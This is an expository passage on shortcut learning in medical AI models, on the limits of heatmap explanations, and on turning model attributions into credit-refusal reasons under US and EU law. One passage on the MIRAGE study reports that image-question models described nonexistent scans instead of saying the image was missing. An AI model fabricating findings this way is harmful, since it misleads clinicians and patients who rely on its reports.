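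An input can also be a proxy for something else. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied portable chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a neural network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the type of scanner to help predict it.

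A leaked outcome is information that exists only because someone has already discovered the outcome. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Tests at other hospitals might not expose the fault, because doctors there use chest tubes too.

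### A right model for the wrong use

Whether an anomaly is an error can depend on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths among pneumonia patients should want a model that includes the lower risk for patients with asthma. In the invented hospitals, 5% is the correct forecast as long as patients with asthma keep getting intensive care. But if a doctor used that forecast to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could lose the intensive care that keeps their risk at 5%.

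Other effects are wrong for any use. The pneumonia model's curve for age drops above 100, but very few patients were that old, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop isn't real. If so, it would mislead an insurer as much as a doctor. More data from the same hospitals would probably make the drop disappear, but would only confirm the effect of asthma. Ordinary accuracy tests can therefore detect patterns the model learned by chance, but not real patterns that are unsuitable for the decision.

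### Repairing the model

Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining the model may only move the anomaly to another input. Suppose that 80% of the patients with asthma wheeze, compared with 10% of the others, and that wheezing has no effect on the risk of death. Without asthma as an input, wheezing appears to protect people, because 130 of the 1,700 patients who wheeze die (7.6%), compared with 820 of the other 8,300 (9.9%).

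In the slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana therefore recommends keeping the suspicious inputs during training and editing the model afterwards. If asthma is included, the model attributes the whole difference to it and none to wheezing. The builder can then set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

Setting the term to zero gives patients with asthma a risk of just under 10%, which is only half their true risk under ordinary care. Redrawing it to give 20% would be correct, but that figure has to come from medical knowledge or other data, because these records don't contain it. Accuracy tests don't help judge the repair either. If asthma is the only input, the correct repair lowers the model's AUC on the hospitals' records from 0.53 to 0.47, which is worse than guessing, because patients with asthma died less often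 in those records.

Boosted trees and neural networks have no single asthma term to edit. Caruana and colleagues mention alternatives the 1990s project could have used, such as retraining the network without asthma patients or relabeling all asthma patients as deaths to reflect the care they received. But relabeling would have confused needing care with dying.

Caruana and colleagues warn that an additive model's curves still describe correlations rather than causes after editing, and that some of them would change if the model were retrained with inputs added or removed. A detail in a curve might come from overfitting, another input, something nobody measured or a real cause. Doctors noticed the asthma term because it contradicted what they knew, but they could easily miss an equally misleading term that matched their expectations.

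### Shortcuts in images

In image recognition, researchers usually call this kind of anomaly a shortcut, or a Clever Hans effect. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut in a model that recognised horses. Their heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its contribution to the score, highlighted a tag in the corner of many horse pictures that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. When the researchers pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

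Similar cases occur in medical imaging. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the institution.

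Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by choosing training images so that the pneumonia rate differed between the two institutions while the overall rate stayed at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the institution predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the same institutions and the worse it tended to do elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the result changed with it.

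DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced an extreme case from the pandemic by copying the approach of several published models. All the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. This is the same lack of overlap as in the asthma example. The models lost half their predictive performance on images from elsewhere.

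Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and added arrows. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. This changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches did. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results at another hospital don't rule out shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray taken anywhere, so if the same sex is more likely to have the disease at both hospitals, the shortcut will work at both.

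A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested datasets instead of models. It trained networks to respond to one possible shortcut each, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether they could separate positive images from negative ones. The networks could do this in COVIDx, a widely available dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

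### Findings from 2026

Shortcuts remain common in newer medical models. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* reports a University of Warwick study that used more than 8,000 samples from four types of cancer. Some models that seemed to detect mutations in the BRAF gene from microscope images relied partly on microsatellite instability, another tumour feature that often occurs with the mutation. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at tumours that shared such a feature. On some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess.

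Comparing cases within a group that shares the suspected shortcut is a useful test because it doesn't require a heatmap or access to the model's workings. But someone has to suspect the shortcut and record it for each case.

Models that answer questions about images can also take a shortcut by relying on the wording of the question. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested such models on standard benchmarks without giving them the images. For every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. A small model trained only on the text of questions and answers beat both the leading models and human radiologists on a set of questions about chest X-rays. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* adds that the models usually described a nonexistent image instead of pointing out that it was missing. Testing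 a model without the image can reveal a shortcut in the question that a heatmap of the image can't.

A heatmap can also look convincing without showing much about the individual patient. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four models. On typical chest X-rays, the models' heatmaps located disease no better than a template of where it usually appears. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, clearly responded to the disease's position in the image, but only in unusual cases. A radiologist who sees the right area highlighted in a few typical cases therefore learns little about whether the model found the disease there.

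### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In many of these examples, researchers already had a shortcut in mind or noticed something as obvious as a tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted one of three shortcuts in training images of hands, knees and dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images changed the model's answer to the class associated with that shortcut more than 85% of the time. In the normal models they trained for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

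They then compared the heatmaps with a map that highlighted only the shortcut, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical and two random images usually score well below 0.1. For models that relied on the tag, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays. Users who suspect a visible shortcut can therefore often confirm it by examining images that contain it. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal models that ignored it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog pictures, these false alarms scored 0.73 to 0.81. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

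If users don't suspect a shortcut, they may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of the two kinds of model on such images and concluded that the maps didn't reliably reveal the fault. But for three of the methods, the similarity between the maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays, so the maps did differ. A user couldn't tell whether this difference was a warning sign without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ.

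In a more direct test, 200 people saw a dog-breed model's predictions, in most cases with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using the model. For models that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation. It fell to 3 with any of the explanations if participants hadn't been told about possible shortcuts. The explanations made people less confident, but not enough to reject the faulty models. When participants knew about possible shortcuts, only one explanation method lowered the median to 2. It measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names, such as stripes.

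Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contained more information than people could see. They also criticised the similarity measure because, on simple test images, it gave heatmaps of pure noise a score of 0.965, when a perfect explanation scored 1. They trained a classifier to tell from an explanation alone whether a model relied on a shortcut. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with lists of the most influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the shortcut was missing from the picture.

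This shows that the explanations contain the information, but the classifier had a large advantage over a real user. Cardozo and colleagues trained it on explanations from 70 models with the same planted shortcut and 70 without it, while a user who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples to learn from.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had shown one way to manage without them. Their program groups the heatmaps of a whole dataset by similarity, so a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. The groups showed that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make each picture square, because the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when inspecting the heatmaps by hand. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

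The method still depends on a person recognising that a group looks wrong. That is easier in an additive model, where each term has a name and a doctor knows whether it should raise or lower the score. Nobody has a similar expectation for a single pixel. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can also use shortcuts that people can't see in a scan, such as traces of a patient's sex, age or race. A heatmap may show where such a trace is, but a viewer would see only ordinary tissue there.

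Repairing an image model is also harder than editing a curve. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a second network, trained on a small amount of unbiased data, to guide the first away from the shortcut. This can work only if someone knows the bias well enough to collect data without it. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* instead uses the heatmap during training to push the network towards the medically relevant area. But once developers have trained a network to produce a good heatmap, the heatmap is no longer independent evidence that the shortcut has gone. They would have to check by changing the image itself, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

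## Attribution as the reason for a credit decision

When an American lender refuses someone credit, the applicant has a right to know why. If a complex model produced the refusal, the lender can look for the reasons among the inputs with the largest attributions. But an input with a large attribution may not be the one the applicant should change, and it may not even have affected the decision.

### The American duty to give reasons

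The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, cover refusals and other "adverse actions", such as cutting a borrower's credit limit. Section 1002.9 of the regulation requires the lender to give specific principal reasons, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the passage that bars a lender from saying only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

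The official commentary on this section from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with credit. A lender whose model has learned a causal anomaly therefore has to disclose the input involved if it was a principal reason for the refusal. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

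Lenders may name only scored factors as reasons, which is a good reason to avoid conditional removal here. In the population where recent movers always have late payments, conditional removal credits the move with 8.33 points, but a lender whose formula ignores moving couldn't lawfully cite it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. According to the commentary, disclosing these factors does not replace giving the reasons for the refusal.

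The CFPB also issued two circulars about complex models. The first, Circular 2022-03, said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) notes that it also told lenders to validate the accuracy of any method that explains a model by approximating it. The second, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned lenders not to choose reasons from the bureau's sample forms that didn't accurately describe their real reasons. *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), by the law firm Covington, objected that the second circular conflicted with existing law and that the bureau had written it without public input.

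The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, because the regulation and its commentary require it. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new Circular 2026-03 with much the same content as the first, but this may be a mistaken reference to Circular 2022-03.

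In April 2026, the bureau issued a major revision of Regulation B. It removed liability for disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes for particular groups. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* and a detailed account in the National Law Review both list these three changes, none of which concerns notices. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A lawsuit against it was still in progress in August, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

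### From attributions to a notice

To write a notice from attributions, a lender has to choose a comparison group, combine related inputs, rank them and put the result into words.

Under the commentary, the lender can compare the applicant's result on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

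These two comparisons can produce different reasons. Suppose the lender in the invented example refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. Compared with all applicants, the applicant who scores 60 gets 17.5 points for late payments and 12.5 for high debt, so the notice would list late payments first. But the accepted applicants closest to the cutoff all have late payments and low debt. Compared with them, the same applicant gets 30 points for high debt and none for late payments, so the notice would mention only debt.

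Grouping related inputs can also change the order of the reasons, because several small credits can add up to the largest total, as with the duplicate records of late payments earlier. It also makes the reasons more stable when the lender retrains the model. But if the groups are too broad, the reasons become vague. "Credit history" may be accurate, but the applicant can't tell from it which record to check.

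The lender should then rank only the inputs that raised the applicant's risk. If it ranks inputs by the size of their credits and ignores the sign, the notice might list an input that counted in the applicant's favour.

Finally, the lender has to describe each reason accurately. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage because it wasn't sure the applicant's income would continue. The applicant earned enough at the time, so "insufficient income" would have been wrong. The article suggests saying that the bank couldn't determine whether the income was stable or would continue. A program that translates every input about income into "insufficient income" could easily make this mistake.

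Attributions also miss any rules the lender applies outside the model. If the lender refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, the notice has to give the bankruptcy as the reason, however little it contributed to the score.

### The largest contributor and the easiest change

With the cutoff at 50, the applicant who scores 60 would be accepted if either the late payments or the high debt were removed. Late payments contribute more to the score when this applicant is compared with all applicants, but they can stay on a credit record for years. Paying off the debt may be much quicker, which would make debt the easier input to change.

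With a cutoff at 25, high debt still gets 12.5 points when the applicant is compared with all applicants, so a notice based on attributions might list it as a reason for the refusal. But if the applicant paid off the debt, the score would fall only to 30 and the lender would refuse again. A comparison with the accepted applicants closest to the cutoff, who have high debt but no late payments, correctly gives all the credit to late payments.

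Comparing the applicant with people who only just passed therefore often comes closer to explaining the decision than comparing the applicant with everyone. But with the cutoff at 50, this comparison leaves out late payments, even though the lender would have accepted the applicant without them.

An input with a large attribution can reasonably be called a reason for the score, as long as the comparison is clear. Before saying that a different input would have led to acceptance, the lender has to change the input and run the model again. Even then, the result assumes that nothing else changes. Blattner and colleagues give the example of someone who pays down credit cards by taking out personal loans, which could cancel much of the improvement.

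### Testing commercial tools

Blattner and colleagues tested how well existing tools find reasons and possible changes. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford ran the study together. Seven technology companies took part, six of them in the tests of credit refusals, and the researchers also included open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

All the tools explained the same four models, trained on American credit-bureau data from 2009 to 2017. The logistic regression and the small neural network were simple models with relatively few inputs, while the boosted-tree model and the larger neural network used hundreds. The complex models were more accurate, with an AUC of 0.871 for the boosted trees and 0.820 for the logistic regression.

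The researchers chose 3,000 credit card applicants whose risk of default was above 10% according to the boosted trees, and treated them as refused. Five companies named the four main drivers of each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source versions.

The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they used two tests of fidelity, or faithfulness. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model accepted that applicant, something other than those inputs must have mattered. In the second, they improved the four inputs and measured how much the predicted risk of default changed.

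| How the tool chose the inputs | Matching applicants accepted, complex models | Matching applicants accepted, logistic regression | Change in risk, complex models | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 0 points | +1 point |

For complex models, choosing the largest positive Shapley values clearly worked best. Tools that ignored the sign did worse, and with one of them the model accepted 24% of the matching applicants. LIME was hardly better than chance on complex models. On logistic regression, it reduced the risk more on average than Shapley values did, perhaps because LIME approximates a model with a linear formula.

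A wrong reason can also pass the matching test. If all recent movers have late payments, an explanation that names the move and high debt would pass, because every applicant with both would get a score of 60. But the formula ignores the move, so changing only that answer would leave the score the same and show that the explanation is wrong.

Improving the four inputs rarely reversed a refusal. For the complex models, improving the inputs chosen by even the best tool brought only 15% of people below the 10% cutoff. The tool may still have chosen the right inputs, since each of several hundred inputs may have only a small effect, and many of the 3,000 people were far above the cutoff.

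### Different tools, different reasons

Two tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal. Tools that picked the inputs with the largest positive Shapley values agreed on an average of 2.4 of the four inputs for logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. For LIME, the averages were 1.1 and 0.3. Some of the disagreement was between closely related inputs. When the researchers grouped the inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balances and credit limits, the Shapley tools' average for the complex models rose from 1.8 to 2.25. An applicant could still get a partly different notice if the lender changed software.

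The choice of model made a larger difference. With the same Shapley method, the reasons for the boosted trees and the larger neural network overlapped by only 30%, although the models were similarly accurate. Blattner and colleagues point out that different models can learn different patterns, so the low overlap isn't necessarily a fault. But it means that another lender might refuse the same applicant for different reasons.

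### Finding a way to be accepted

The companies also had to suggest changes that could get each person accepted within a year. The researchers told them which inputs could change in that time and how much people's records usually changed, and asked for about four changes per person but allowed more.

| Model | Average number of changes | People accepted after the changes | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
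|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

Two results had high acceptance rates but would not make useful advice. One tool got 98% of people accepted by the boosted trees but suggested an average of 235 changes per person. Another result, for logistic regression, reached 100% with four changes each, but 52% of those changes were outside the range seen in the data.

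The suggested changes often had little overlap with the reasons for refusal. For 25% to 37% of people, depending on the model, the two lists had no input in common. The tools also differed in what they suggested changing, and for 62% to 88% of people, two tools' suggestions had no input in common.

These figures may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers didn't check whether the inputs on the two lists were closely related. People just above the cutoff might also have had easier ways to be accepted than the sample as a whole. The study also didn't test finished notices. The data provider had hidden the names of some inputs from the companies, and nobody translated the results into words for applicants.

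Blattner and colleagues don't consider the results an argument against complex models. A simple model may be easier for an applicant to satisfy on paper, but it has so few inputs that it can miss real improvements in the applicant's finances. They also conclude that predicting the effect of a change in behaviour requires knowing about causes, which can't be learned from the data alone.

### The European right to an explanation

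European law puts more emphasis on whether the applicant can understand and challenge a decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

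The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

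The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, though its wording doesn't require this in every case. The lender might tell the applicant who scores 60 that it would have accepted the same application with low debt. An attribution doesn't contain this information.

*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises the earlier SCHUFA ruling of 2023, in which the court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if it plays a determining role in the lender's choice. Under Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, consumers can also ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

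Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of certain decisions made using high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so credit applicants may get this right later.

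### Lawful but unhelpful explanations

Some researchers argue that an explanation can meet these requirements and still be of little use to the applicant. SmarterArticles describes three papers from 2026. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed research meant to connect the law with explanation methods and found that most of it fails to do so. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong.

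Suppose, in the invented score, that the late payments on the applicant's record belong to somebody else. They still get 17.5 points compared with the average, just as they would if the record were correct. The attribution describes how the model used the record, so it can't reveal the mistake.

An applicant may be able to tell when the reason given for a credit decision is based on a mistake. Someone who has never paid late and receives a notice that gives late payments as the reason knows which record to dispute. The CFPB's withdrawn 2023 circular described correcting mistakes as one purpose of notices, along with preventing discrimination and helping people improve their credit. But applicants can catch mistakes only in facts they can check. They can't tell from a notice whether the model gives the age of their car too much weight, or whether it is wrong about people like them.

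The objection that reasons don't help people get accepted has better support. Blattner and colleagues found that even the best tools for finding reasons often failed to find realistic changes. American law requires only the reasons, and Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that their test of possible changes went beyond it. Lenders who comply can cite this in their defense, but it doesn't make their notices more useful.

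A lender could instead give the principal reasons and, separately, a realistic change that it has tested on the model. If it can't find one, it could say so, rather than let the applicant assume that addressing the listed reasons will be enough. The applicant would still need a way to challenge a wrong record or an unreasonable model, so the European right to human review matters as well as the explanation.
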